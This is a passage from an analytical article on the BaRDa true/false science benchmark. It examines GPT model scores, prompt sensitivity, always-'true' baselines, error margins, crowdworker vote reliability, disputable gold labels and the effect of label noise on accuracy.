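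But a shared prompt can also favour a model by accident. On MMLU-Pro, a test of difficult questions from many subjects, Aali and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3 Mini beat Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 77.1% to 76.3% with the standard prompt. With the best prompt for each model, Claude won by 80.6% to 78.4%. Rankings changed on five of their seven tests. *Optimization before Evaluation* (2026) also found that optimising prompts changed rankings, and recommends it as a standard step when choosing a model for an application. *Flaw or Artifact?* found that much prompt sensitivity comes from clumsy answer extraction, but this does little to defend BaRDa, where nearly all replies were a bare "yes" or "no" and left little to extract.

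The objection is strongest where scores are close. GPT-3.5 beat GPT-3 davinci by two points on BaRDa, and a different prompt could plausibly reverse that order. The 13-point gap between GPT-3 curie and GPT-4 is less likely to depend on the prompt, though perhaps it still could. In the study by Aali and colleagues, the best prompt added 12.6 points for the weakest model, Qwen3 4B, and only 2.3 for the strongest, o3 Mini. Most of that gain came from step-by-step reasoning, which BaRDa's prompt rules out.

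Epoch AI made a reasonable compromise by giving every model the same instruction but choosing that instruction after comparing candidates on a dozen models. Clark and colleagues report no such comparison for BaRDa. Testing even three or four alternative prompts on a few hundred statements would show whether the ranking of the four models depends on the wording.

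## What did four GPT models score, and how much of that is the share of true statements?

GPT-3 curie matched BaRDa's gold labels on 74.1% of all 9,000 statements, GPT-3 davinci on 80.6%, GPT-3.5 on 82.6% and GPT-4 on 87.1%. Clark and colleagues published these scores in 2023, along with scores for the unanimous subset, the 3,275 statements that every crowdworker who rated them marked true. The table compares both sets of scores with those of a hypothetical model that always answers "true".

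| Model | All 9,000 statements | Difference from always-true | Unanimous subset |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always "true" | 74.2% | 0 | 100% |
| GPT-3 curie | 74.1% | −0.1 | 84.2% |
| GPT-3 davinci | 80.6% | +6.4 | 87.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 82.6% | +8.4 | 88.5% |
| GPT-4 | 87.1% | +12.9 | 91.9% |

Factual accuracy rose with each model, from curie to davinci, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Reasoning accuracy, in the same order, was 63.1%, 78.0%, 71.8% and 79.2%. From davinci to GPT-3.5, reasoning accuracy fell by 6.2 points while factual accuracy rose by 2.0, so an exam that mixes the two could have shown either a gain or a loss.

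### What always answering "true" would score

BaRDa labels 6,681 of its 9,000 statements true, so always answering "true" would score 74.2%, about 24 points above the 50% expected from random guessing. Curie also scored about 24 points above random guessing, but it matched about a dozen fewer labels than always answering "true" would. Davinci scored 31 points above random guessing but only 6.4 points above the always-true score. GPT-4 covered half of the distance between the always-true score and 100%.

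The curie model could have got this score without always saying "yes". A model can get the always-true score and still partly distinguish true statements from false ones, if it wrongly rejects about as many true statements as it rightly rejects false ones. We would need to know how often the model said "yes" to tell these cases apart.

The unanimous subset doesn't help with that, because it contains only true statements. The program that prints "yes" would score 100% on it and beat all four models. The rise from Curie's 84.2% to GPT-4's 91.9% could therefore come from better knowledge or from a greater tendency to answer "yes". The subset does give a minimum for the number of true statements each model got wrong, which is about 517 for Curie, 403 for davinci, 377 for GPT-3.5 and 265 for GPT-4.

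### How often curie said "yes"

Clark and colleagues also published a count, related to a separate consistency score, that we can use to estimate how curie behaved on false statements. Curie accepted every statement in 2,598 of the 3,000 reasoning steps. If each step has three statements, as the total of 9,000 suggests, and the count and the accuracy score come from the same answers, then curie said "yes" at least 3 × 2,598 = 7,794 times.

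Let a be the number of true statements it accepted and f the number of false statements it accepted. An accuracy of 74.1% means about 6,669 matches, made up of the true statements it accepted and the false ones it rejected:

- a + f ≥ 7,794
- a + (2,319 − f) = 6,669, so a − f = 4,350

Subtracting the second line from the first gives 2f ≥ 3,444, so curie accepted at least 1,722 of the 2,319 false statements. It rejected at most 597, so its accuracy on false statements was at most about 26%. If it rejected exactly 597, its accuracy on true statements would be 91%, and its balanced accuracy, the average of the two, would be about 58%, compared with 50% for guessing. That 58% is the maximum, because if curie accepted more false statements, it would have to accept equally many more true ones to keep its overall score at 74.1%. Since there are fewer false statements, its accuracy on them would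 fall by more than its accuracy on true statements would rise.

Curie's 84.2% on the unanimous subset is a poor estimate of its accuracy on all true statements. At that rate, curie would have accepted about 5,625 true statements and, to reach 74.1% overall, about 1,275 false ones. The total of 6,900 is nearly 900 fewer acceptances than the count requires. Crowdworkers rated only premises written by Entailer and GPT-3, so the subset excludes the EntailmentBank sentences and QASC facts. Those mostly came from people and school materials, and curie may well have accepted them more often.

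Even so, the count and the subset are hard to reconcile. Because curie's score almost equals the always-true score, it must have wrongly rejected nearly as many statements as it rightly rejected. It wrongly rejected at least 517, so it rejected at least about 1,020 in total. If it accepted everything in 2,598 steps, these rejections all fall in the other 402, which contain only 1,206 statements. Curie would have had to reject nearly everything in those steps, which would be strange for any model. Perhaps the two figures come from different runs, or the count means something slightly different from what it appears to. The 58% ceiling is only as reliable as that count, but the comparison with the always-true score does not depend on it.

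Nobody can now check this by running curie again, because OpenAI shut down its GPT-3 models on January 4, 2024, about a month after BaRDa appeared, according to *Deprecations*, the company's list of retired models. OpenAI set October 23, 2026 as the shutdown date for the standard versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Only the original answers, if Clark and colleagues kept them, would show how many times each model answered "yes".

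### The margin of error

Researchers have mostly reported scores of this kind without an error bar, as *evalci* (2026) complains in presenting a software library for calculating them. A rough one for BaRDa takes a line of arithmetic. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger pool of possible questions. The standard error, which measures how far a score would typically move if someone drew a new set, is then

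√(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the score and n the number of questions. For GPT-4, with p = 0.871 and n = 9,000, this is 0.35 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives the usual 95% margin, about 0.7 points either way, or a range from 86.4% to 87.8%. Curie's margin is 0.9 points.

These margins are probably too small, because the formula assumes that each statement is drawn independently, but BaRDa's statements come in groups of three on a single topic. A model that classifies whales as fish may get both a premise and the conclusion wrong for that reason, so the two errors are hardly independent.

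Some sentences probably occur more than once. The 500 EntailmentBank steps come from only 177 trees, and in a tree the conclusion of one step is a premise of the step above it. If BaRDa includes both steps, the test counts that sentence twice. The 1,500 QASC conclusions are probably all different, but Khot and colleagues got nearly eleven questions from each seed fact. Crowdworkers may therefore have composed many of the conclusions from the same seed facts, and these would overlap in content.

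Miller recommends a clustered standard error, which accounts for how much the answers within a group tend to be right or wrong together. If they always are, each group counts as one observation. For groups of three, that would multiply the margin by √3, about 1.7, and raise GPT-4's to 1.2 points. Larger groups, such as all the steps from one tree or one seed fact, could widen it further. In Miller's calculations with Anthropic's models, the clustered error was 1.10 times the simple one for one reading test and 3.05 times for DROP, which asks 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The DROP multiplier would give GPT-4 a margin of 2.1 points on BaRDa, though nothing suggests that BaRDa's groups are as closely linked as questions about one passage.

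The margin of error for the gap between two models depends on the errors of both. GPT-3.5's lead of 2.0 points over davinci has a simple margin of 1.1 points. If each model got the statements in a step either all right or all wrong, the margin would be about 2.0, and the lead would barely differ from zero. Because both models judged the same statements, it is better to subtract one model's result from the other's on each statement and calculate the error of those differences, as Miller recommends. Models tend to get the same questions wrong, so much of the error from the choice of statements cancels out. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two models' results, the simple margin would shrink from 1.1 points to 0.8. This method also requires each model's answers to individual statements.

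GPT-4 scored 13 points higher than curie, a gap far larger than any of these margins of error. But the margins cover only the uncertainty from which statements were chosen. Label errors and prompt wording can shift a score no matter how many statements the test has.

### Statements that GPT-3 wrote

GPT-3 wrote about 3,000 of the 9,000 statements, as premises to support the QASC facts, and two of the models tested are versions of GPT-3. Some of the false statements are therefore GPT-3's own errors. If it wrote a false premise because it had learned something wrong, it would probably answer "yes" when asked whether the premise is true, and lose the point. Newer OpenAI models might make the same mistake, while a model from another company, trained on different data, might be less likely to.

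The true premises could have the opposite effect. GPT-3 wrote them itself, so it should tend to label them true. Since crowdworkers voted most of the premises true, the gain in accuracy on true premises might outweigh the loss on false ones. GPT-3, like Entailer, may also have written some false premises that it would label false if asked about them directly.

The best evidence of harm comes from tests that researchers built to be hard for a particular model. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) took four existing datasets and removed the questions that a chosen model found easy. They repeated this with 18 different models, each time ranking all 18 on the remaining questions. When the questions had been filtered with the same pretrained model, a model never rose in the ranking, and all but the weakest,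 which had no room to fall, dropped several places. BaRDa is a much milder case, since Clark and colleagues never selected statements because GPT-3 got them wrong. But they chose the steps partly to get false statements, which may have given GPT-3's mistakes a larger share of the test than they had of its writing.

Whether models related to GPT-3 would also make those mistakes depends on how similar models' errors are. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked at random. Having the same developer added only about 2 points to this agreement, and about 7 points on another set. So models from other companies would probably also get wrong the statements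 that GPT-3 did, and OpenAI's own models would be only modestly more likely to do so. This evidence is indirect, because two models that both get a true/false question wrong necessarily give the same answer.

Newer tests have found little bias of this kind in either direction. *DevBench* (2026), a test of programming ability, had three models from different companies each write 684 candidate problems. Models did not do significantly better or worse on problems written by a model from their own family. *M-GATE* (2026), a grammar and translation test, kept questions that members of a panel of models got wrong. OpenAI's models did no better on the questions that qualified without the OpenAI panel member's failures, but *M-GATE* still advises caution about the scores of panel models and their close relatives.

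In *Silencer*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) had seven models each write a test, and found that on average a model did better on its own test than its results on a human-made one would predict. The advantage was about 10% of the average model's score in mathematics and 6% in language understanding. Most of it arose because each model also supplied the answers to its test, and so marked its own mistakes as correct. That could not happen in BaRDa, where people voted on whether GPT-3's premises were true. In language understanding, the remaining advantages, from familiar topics and style, came to little more than 1% of the average score. If the same held for BaRDa, GPT-3 would gain about one point from writing the whole test, and less from writing part of it.

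GPT-3's authorship probably has a small effect on the scores, and even the direction of that effect is uncertain. It cannot plausibly explain the 13-point gap between curie and GPT-4, but it could matter for the 2-point gap between davinci and GPT-3.5. One could test this directly by scoring each model separately on the premises GPT-3 wrote, the premises Entailer wrote, and the sentences from EntailmentBank. If davinci did unusually badly on GPT-3's false premises compared with Entailer's, its own errors would be the likely reason.

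### Which parts of the progression survive

The published scores give a range for each model's balanced accuracy, even without the count for curie. GPT-4, for example, missed 12.9% of the labels, about 1,161. At least 265 of these misses were on true statements, because it rejected that many true statements in the unanimous subset. At most 896 were on false statements, so it rejected at least 61% of the false statements, and its balanced accuracy was at least 79%. If all its misses were on true statements, its balanced accuracy was 91%.

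| Model | Labels missed | Lowest possible accuracy on false statements | Possible balanced accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3 curie | 2,331 | 22% | 57% to 83% |
| GPT-3 davinci | 1,746 | 42% | 68% to 87% |
| GPT-3.5 | 1,566 | 49% | 72% to 88% |
| GPT-4 | 1,161 | 61% | 79% to 91% |

If the count of 2,598 steps is right, curie's range for balanced accuracy narrows to 57% to 58%, and every other model clearly beats it. GPT-4 would then be at least 20 points ahead in balanced accuracy, compared with 13 points in plain accuracy. The large share of true statements would have made curie look more accurate than it was, and the improvement look smaller. If the count is wrong, the ranges for curie and GPT-4 overlap slightly, but curie could reach the top of its range only by labelling every false statement correctly and making all its mistakes on true ones. Nothing else in its results suggests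 such an extreme lean towards "no".

GPT-4 also improved on GPT-3.5 in plain accuracy, by 4.5 points on all statements and 3.4 on the unanimous subset. Both gains exceed their margins of error, even if the correct margins are 1.7 times as wide as the simple ones. GPT-4 was therefore better at recognising true statements, but whether it was better at rejecting false ones is less certain, because the ranges for balanced accuracy overlap a good deal.

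The gain from davinci to GPT-3.5 is the least certain. On the unanimous subset it is 0.8 points, within the simple margin of 1.6, and on all statements it could disappear under a different prompt or a proper correction for grouping. It is also doubtful as a step between generations, because the davinci version from November 2022 is text-davinci-003, which OpenAI classifies as part of the GPT-3.5 series, as quoted in Microsoft Learn's *Is text-davinci-003 GPT 3.0 and different from ChatGPT, GPT-3.5?*.

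## How reliable is a crowdworkers' vote on a science statement?

Crowdworkers decided roughly 5,000 of BaRDa's 9,000 gold labels by majority vote, with three votes per statement. The vote's reliability depends on how often each crowdworker is right and whether they tend to make the same mistakes.

Suppose that each of three raters judges a statement correctly with probability p, and that their errors are independent, so that one rater's error makes another's no more likely. All three are right with probability p³. Exactly two are right with probability 3p²(1 − p), because any of the three could be the one who is wrong. The majority is right in both cases, which gives a total of

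p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = p²(3 − 2p)

Suppose three crowdworkers label a statement independently, and each has a chance p of being right. If all three agree, the chance that they are right is p³ / (p³ + (1 − p)³), which is the chance that all three are right divided by the chance that all three agree. This is higher than the chance that a single worker is right if p is between 0.5 and 1.

| Each rater is right | Majority of three is right | Unanimous vote is right |
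| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.999 |
| 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.38 |

A two-to-one vote is much weaker evidence than a unanimous one. If each rater is independently right with probability p, two raters are right and one is wrong with probability 3p²(1 − p), and one is right and two are wrong with probability 3p(1 − p)². The majority is therefore right in exactly a fraction p of two-to-one votes, so a label that won by this margin is no more reliable than a single rater's opinion. Clark and colleagues chose the reasoning steps on which crowdworkers agreed most, which should have removed many of these weak labels. If errors were independent, very few wrong labels would remain.

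*Get Another Label?* (Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis, 2008) gives the formula for the accuracy of a majority vote among any odd number of raters, where p is the probability that a single rater is correct. Voting improves on a single rater only if p is above 0.5, and below that, adding raters makes the result worse. If p is 0.7, using three raters instead of one raises accuracy from 70% to 78%, but if p is 0.9, going from three raters to eleven adds little.

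When raters differ in accuracy, their majority vote can be less accurate than the best of them. For example, if three raters are right 65%, 80% and 95% of the time, their majority is right 91% of the time. If one of three raters clicks at random, voting has no benefit at all. The random vote decides the label only when the other two disagree, so if each of those two is right with probability p, the majority is right with probability p² + p(1 − p) = p, the same as either of them alone.

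### Mistakes that raters share

If raters are picked at random from a large pool, p is the share of the pool who would judge a given statement correctly. This share differs between statements. Nearly everyone knows that dogs are animals, but far fewer know that a magnet will not pick up copper. Using one average p for all statements ignores this difference and makes a vote look more reliable than it is.

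Suppose three raters vote on each of 100 invented statements. Each rater is right 95% of the time on 90 of them, but only 35% of the time on the other ten, which touch on a popular misconception. Using the average accuracy, p = 0.89, the majority-vote formula predicts 3.4 wrong labels. The expected number is 7.8, of which 7.2 are among the ten misleading statements. Hiring more raters doesn't help, because a very large crowd would label the 90 easy statements correctly and all ten misleading ones wrongly.

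Keeping only unanimous votes also helps less than expected. In this example, about 80 statements would get a unanimous vote, and 3.4% of those labels would be wrong. If errors were independent and p were 0.89 for every statement, only 0.2% would be wrong. Requiring unanimity is good at removing careless mistakes and vague statements, but it keeps false statements that everybody believes.

An alternative to majority voting weights each rater by estimated skill. A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published the classic version in 1979. A program starts with provisional labels, such as the majority votes. For each rater, it calculates how often that person answered "yes" to statements labeled true and how often to statements labeled false. It uses these rates to estimate the probability that each statement is true, then repeats both steps with the updated labels until the results settle.

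Keeping two rates per rater helps identify raters who lean towards one answer. Someone who answers "yes" to everything gets every true statement right, but their "yes" carries no information, so the method gives it no weight. Crowdworkers voted about 74% of BaRDa's premises true, so such a rater would have matched the majority most of the time and been hard to spot from agreement alone.

In *SQUARE*, Sheshadri and Lease compared this method with majority voting on crowdsourced datasets that already had trusted labels. Averaged over seven datasets with two possible answers, the method was right 82.2% of the time and majority voting 79.2%. In the dataset most like BaRDa, crowdworkers judged whether one sentence follows from another. The method made little difference there because majority voting was already right 91.9% of the time. The gap was much larger in a simulation with raters who were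 right 65% of the time on average, where the method was right 85.3% of the time and majority voting 67.2%.

The Dawid and Skene method would probably not have changed many of BaRDa's labels, since the statements were fairly easy and the researchers kept those with the most agreement. It would not have fixed shared misconceptions either. Like majority voting, it assumes that raters' errors are independent given the true answer. If most raters believe something false, the method treats the few who know better as mistaken and gives their votes less weight. Correcting such a label requires outside information, such as an expert's judgment or a reference book.

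### What the public knows and what crowdworkers know

The National Science Board's *Correct answers to individual factual knowledge questions, by respondent characteristic* (2020) gives results from a 2018 survey of 1,175 US adults. Of these, 86% correctly answered that the centre of the Earth is very hot, but only 50% rejected the statement that antibiotics kill viruses as well as bacteria, and 46% accepted that electrons are smaller than atoms. The majority vote of three adults picked at random would be wrong about electrons more often than right.

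Survey respondents could also answer "don't know", which the National Science Board counted as incorrect, along with refusals. A score of 46% therefore does not mean that 54% of adults think electrons are larger than atoms. If, for example, 46% answered correctly, 24% answered incorrectly and 30% didn't know, then 66% of those who gave an answer would be right, and a majority vote of three of them would be right 73% of the time. The survey's figures are best read as the lowest plausible values of p for a crowd of ordinary adults.

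Crowdworkers also differ from the general public. In *Does the Sun revolve around the Earth?*, Cooper and Farid (2016) asked 1,014 US workers on Mechanical Turk seven questions from the same survey. The workers averaged 90% correct, compared with 65% for the general public in the 2012 edition. The table compares their answers with those from the 2018 survey and shows what the formula implies for a vote of three.

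| Statement | US adults, 2018 | Majority of three adults | Mechanical Turk workers | Majority of three workers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The centre of the Earth is very hot (true) | 86% | 95% | 98% | 99.9% |
| All radioactivity is man-made (false) | 68% | 76% | 90% | 97% |
| Electrons are smaller than atoms (true) | 46% | 44% | 82% | 91% |
| Lasers work by focusing sound waves (false) | 44% | 41% | 83% | 92% |

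The workers were younger than the general public and more often had degrees, but weighting their answers to match the public's age, sex and education lowered the average only to 89%. Cooper and Farid doubt that many workers looked up the answers. The thirteen questions took just over two minutes on average, and everyone received 50 cents regardless of their score. The workers did have one advantage over the adults who were interviewed, because their form offered only "true" and "false". A worker who didn't know an answer could guess and be right half the time, whereas an adult who told the interviewer they didn't know scored nothing.

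BaRDa's raters could also search the web, and many of the statements they judged were simpler than any in the survey. A search would settle the question about antibiotics in seconds, but people seldom check what they are sure of, and a worker paid a fixed sum per task loses time by checking. For simple facts, a value of p above 0.9 seems a fair guess. For facts that people often get wrong, p may be nearer 0.8, in which case about one majority vote in ten would be wrong.

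### Statements without a clear answer

A rater who knows every relevant fact may still not know how to vote, because some statements are not clearly true or false. Generic statements such as "birds fly" are the most common example. Tessler and Goodman point out in *The Language of Generalization* (2019) that "Robins lay eggs" sounds true and "Robins are female" does not, although both describe the same half of all robins. "Mosquitos carry malaria" sounds true even though only a tiny fraction do.

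In their account, a generic is true if the share of the kind with the property is above some threshold, but the words don't fix the threshold. "Tall" works the same way, since the height that counts as tall is different for a person and a building. A listener has to infer the threshold from what they know about similar kinds. In many kinds of animal no member lays eggs, so a kind stands out if half its members do, and "Robins lay eggs" tells the listener something accurate. In nearly every kind of animal about half are female, so someone told that robins are female would expect the share to be well above half, and would be misled.

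Two raters who agree about the facts of robins, mosquitoes or metals can therefore vote differently if they set different thresholds. The words "generally true" in BaRDa's instructions don't specify a threshold. For "metal is shiny", one rater might think of polished steel and another of rust and old lead. Neither is mistaken about metals, and more skill or effort wouldn't make their votes agree.

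Missing context causes a different problem. Clark and colleagues say that ambiguous statements are the largest cause of noise in BaRDa's labels, and give three examples:

- "A desk is usually short in length" needs a comparison. A desk is short beside a football field and long beside a pencil.
- "An iron nail has a higher conductivity than other materials" is true if the other materials are wood and plastic, and false if they include copper.
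- "Ice cream is left out of a freezer" describes an event, presumably the opening of an exam question about melting. Without the question there is nothing to agree or disagree with.

The exam question would probably have made the meaning of all three clear. Raters of the Entailer statements saw that question, so they may have agreed easily on a sentence that is unclear on its own. Selecting for agreement removes statements that were unclear to the raters, but not those that are unclear only to the model.

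A majority vote also hides how unclear a statement was, because three votes to none and two votes to one both become "true". Sheng and colleagues describe soft labelling, which records the split instead, so a two-to-one vote becomes a two-thirds chance of "true". Three votes give only a crude estimate, but it would still let a researcher give less weight to the doubtful statements, or report a model's accuracy on them separately, as Clark and colleagues did in a limited way with the unanimous subset.

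### BaRDa's contestable labels

Clark and colleagues illustrate the models' mistakes with a handful of statements, and the gold labels for several of them are debatable.

| Statement | Gold label | Case for the opposite label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| fish have been on earth for 300000000 years | false | Fish appeared about 500 million years ago, so they have certainly been here for 300 million. |
| soil does not contain energy | true | Soil holds heat, and its decaying plant matter holds chemical energy. |
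| a tornado dries out plants | false | Strong wind does draw water out of leaves. |
| the moon revolves around the sun | false | The moon travels around the sun once a year together with the Earth. |
| If you lose weight, you will be happier. | true | Some people will be and others won't. |

The label for the fish statement depends on how one reads "for". Someone who says they have lived in a town for five years normally means about five and no more, and on that reading the statement is false because its number is too low. Read literally, the statement is true, just as a person who has lived in a town for eight years has also lived there for five. A rater who searched the web, found a figure of around 500 million years and voted "no" behaved sensibly, and so did GPT-4 when it answered "yes". Clark and colleagues nevertheless list this answer among GPT-4's factual errors rather than the mistakes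 they attribute to vagueness.

The "true" label on "Soil does not contain energy" is harder to defend, because the statement is false as physics. It may come from a lesson on how plants get their energy from sunlight rather than soil, and a rater with that lesson in mind could well have labeled it true. GPT-4 rejected the statement and lost a point. Clark and colleagues attribute this case to ambiguity, vagueness or subjectivity, along with the statements about tornadoes and losing weight.

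GPT-3 curie lost a point on the moon statement, and Clark and colleagues call its answer an obvious factual error. A teacher would probably agree, because pupils learn that the Earth goes around the sun and the moon goes around the Earth. Scoring against the label tests whether a model gives the expected classroom answer, which is reasonable to test but a little different from whether the statement is true.

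Four of the six GPT-4 mistakes shown in the paper involve a label that a careful reader could dispute. Only "Nut is a kind of food" and "Humans have hearts", both of which GPT-4 called false, look like plain errors. These examples were picked to make a point, so they don't show that two-thirds of GPT-4's 1,161 misses are unfair. But they do suggest that disputable labels make up a larger share of a strong model's misses than of a weak one's, because a strong model like GPT-4 gets most of the easy statements right.

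The clearest mistake is the label "true" for "copper is magnetic" in the paper's opening table, which also marks "a penny is made of copper" and "a penny is magnetic" as true. American pennies have been mostly zinc since 1982. Modern British pennies are magnetic, but because they are steel with a thin coat of copper. According to its caption, the table shows simplified examples, so the released dataset may not contain the same label, and three crowdworkers may not have voted for it. It is still the kind of error that a vote would produce, since many people believe that magnets attract all metals.

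### When agreement is the standard

The CommonClaim dataset, from *Explore, Establish, Exploit* (Casper, Lin and colleagues, 2023), contains 20,000 statements that a version of GPT-3 wrote in response to openings such as "A weird fact:". Two people labelled each statement as true by common knowledge, false by common knowledge, or neither. The third option covered opinions, vague claims and facts that few people know.

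The two raters chose the same label for 60.5% of the statements. For 27.7%, one chose "neither" and the other chose true or false. For 11.7%, or about 2,340 statements, one chose true and the other chose false. Casper and colleagues counted a statement as true or false if one rater chose that label and the other agreed or chose "neither". They counted contradictions as "neither". The final labels were 60% true, 22% false and 18% neither.

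These figures look much worse than one would expect from BaRDa's raters, but the statements were stranger and the third option produced most of the disagreement. When both raters chose true or false, they agreed about 82% of the time. Two independent raters would agree that often if each was right 90% of the time, since 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. A vote of three such raters would be right 97% of the time, by the formula at the start of this section.

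That calculation works only if agreement reflects truth, and CommonClaim shows how it can fail. The dataset labels "Camels store water in twin bags called humps" as true, although camels' humps contain fat. It labels "The blue whale is the largest animal to have ever lived on Earth" as "neither", because the raters thought that most people wouldn't know it. Both labels follow from the question Casper and colleagues asked their raters, which was how likely a typical person would be to know that a statement was true or false. They note that the answers differ from actual truth. Using these labels to measure factual accuracy would penalize a model for correctly calling the camel statement false.

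BaRDa instead asked its raters whether a sentence was generally true. But if they had all believed the camel myth and not looked it up, the label would have been the same. High agreement can occur because raters know the facts or because they share a mistake, and the votes alone don't show which.

*A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (Nguyen, Watts and Whiting, 2025) used judgments by 2,046 Mechanical Turk workers on 4,407 statements, with about 23 workers per statement. Each worker said whether they agreed with a statement and whether they thought most other people would. On "Eighty percent of success is showing up", 12 of 21 people agreed. At that rate of agreement, a majority vote of three workers would label the statement "true" about 60% of the time and "false" about 40%, depending on which workers took the task.

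Nguyen and colleagues argue that tests of common sense wrongly assume every statement has one correct label. People differ widely in what they find obvious, so a high score may only show that a model agrees with the people who wrote the labels. They propose instead measuring how closely a model's judgments match those of a human population. On their measure, a model scores well if it agrees with the majority and also predicts what the majority thinks. Of the 35 models they tested, 25 scored below the median human.

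Each BaRDa label is based on three votes, but in one study the results were unstable even with 23 ratings per statement. When the researchers randomly split the workers into two halves and scored how widely each half accepted each statement as common sense, the two sets of scores correlated at only 0.60.

Science statements differ from proverbs. Whether 80% of success is showing up depends only on what one means by success, but anyone with a magnet can check whether copper is magnetic. If most people say it is, they are wrong. The Pennsylvania data support this distinction to some extent. The researchers gave each statement a score out of 100 that combines how close people came to unanimity with how well they predicted one another's answers. Statements of fact scored 9.38 points higher on average than opinions, and statements about the physical world also scored higher than those about social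 life. Only 1,602 of the 4,407 statements were facts, so the study's overall findings on disagreement do not carry over to a dataset of school science.

A crowdworkers' vote works well for "metal conducts electricity" and for most statements of that kind. It is a cheap substitute for looking up the answer, and a wrong vote is a label error that someone can correct. It works less well for "A desk is usually short in length" or "If you lose weight, you will be happier", where there is nothing to check the vote against. Generic statements fall in between. The share of mosquitoes that carry malaria is a matter of fact, but whether that share is enough to make "mosquitoes carry malaria" true depends on how people use such sentences. A majority vote of competent speakers is then reasonable evidence, as it would be for the meaning of a word.

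### Raters who ask a language model

All of this assumes that crowdworkers judge each statement themselves. Since late 2022 they have been able to ask ChatGPT instead, and if several raters of one statement do so, their votes are no longer independent. If two of three raters copy the same model's answer, that answer becomes the majority label.

Crowdworkers voted on some of BaRDa's statements before they could have consulted ChatGPT. Tafjord and colleagues described the votes on the Entailer premises in a paper from October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The votes on the 3,000 premises written by GPT-3 could be later, since BaRDa appeared in December 2023. If some of those raters consulted ChatGPT, the labels would match its answers too often, and GPT-3.5, the ChatGPT model in the test, would score too high. There is no direct evidence that this happened.

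In a later study, *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran the same five-minute survey on Mechanical Turk and on Prolific, a platform that specialises in research, with about 50 people on each in July and August 2025. They looked for signs of language model use, such as pasted text, and flagged over 80% of participants on Mechanical Turk but under 10% on Prolific. Everyone they recruited had an approval rating above 98%, so a good record with earlier employers was no safeguard. Their count includes anyone who seemed to use a language model for at least one written answer, even if only to tidy the grammar, and they could not confirm individual cases.

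A study funded by Prolific, a competitor of Mechanical Turk, found a lower figure. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, the researchers flagged about 16% of 400 Mechanical Turk responses as probably not human, and fewer than 1% of some 4,800 responses from twelve other companies. They looked for fully automated responses, not for people who got help with an answer, which may explain much of the difference from Xu and Malkin's result. The flagged responses showed poor comprehension. The lead author suspects old-fashioned form-filling scripts, since chatbots did better than people on the same survey. A script that clicks at random would harm a true/false vote because, as described earlier, one such rater out of three cancels the benefit of voting. Sean Westwood, a political scientist who has warned about chatbots in surveys, objects that outsiders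 cannot test Prolific's detection tool.

The most direct evidence on how often crowdworkers use AI comes from Prolific. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 workers who used it at least weekly to their 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026. ChatGPT had helped with only 1% of the submissions, and the rate did not rise over time. About 68% of the workers had used it for a submission at least once, but 5% of them accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. The true rate of AI use could be somewhat higher, because most of these workers also used other AI services that the researchers could not see.

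AI assistance matters for votes on science statements because workers don't use it only for essays. About half of the assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or exact answers, and about half involved knowledge or reasoning. Workers were paid for 99.6% of assisted submissions, including all 60 in which the instructions had clearly banned AI and a payment decision was recorded. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers and found that 44% had seen signs of language models in written answers they had collected from crowdworkers. Nearly all of those had expected it, but half had been unsure what precautions to take.

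It is especially hard to detect when a crowdworker has copied a vote from a language model, because a bare "yes" has no writing style to examine. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, propose comparing raters with one another and with a language model. The researcher gets the model's answer to each question and groups the questions by that answer. A rater who copies the model gives the same answer throughout a group, so they agree with other raters no more often on the same question than on two different questions. Two raters who think for themselves agree more often on the same question, because both are responding to its content.

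The method did well in simulations based on two sets of subjective judgments, where people and models often differ. It would have fewer such differences to use on statements like BaRDa's, because an honest rater and a current language model will give the same answer on nearly every plain fact, such as "metal conducts electricity". Copying the model's answer does little harm on those statements, since the label is still right. It does more harm on statements that the model gets wrong or reads differently from people, which are also where an independent human label is most useful for testing language models.

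## How do wrong labels change the scores?

When a gold label is wrong, a model loses a point for a right answer and gains one for a wrong answer. Since models judge most simple science statements correctly, wrong labels usually lower their scores. The size of the effect depends on how many labels are wrong and on whether the model makes the same mistakes as the crowdworkers.

The simplest case is random error, where a label is as likely to be wrong on a statement the model judges correctly as on one it misjudges. Let a be the model's true accuracy, the share of statements it judges correctly, and let e be the share of labels that are wrong. With only two possible answers, the model matches the label if both are right or both are wrong. The observed accuracy is therefore

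A = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

Suppose a model judges 900 of 1,000 statements correctly and 5% of the labels are wrong. It loses credit for 45 of its correct answers and gets credit for 5 of its 100 mistakes, so it scores 86% instead of 90%. A perfect model's score would equal the share of correct labels, which is 95% here.

Solving the equation for a gives the true accuracy behind an observed score:

a = (A − e) / (1 − 2e)

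| Share of wrong labels | GPT-3 curie | GPT-3 davinci | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% (the published scores) | 74.1% | 80.6% | 82.6% | 87.1% |
| 5% | 77% | 84% | 86% | 91% |
| 10% | 80% | 88% | 91% | 96% |
| 12.9% | 82% | 91% | 94% | 100% |

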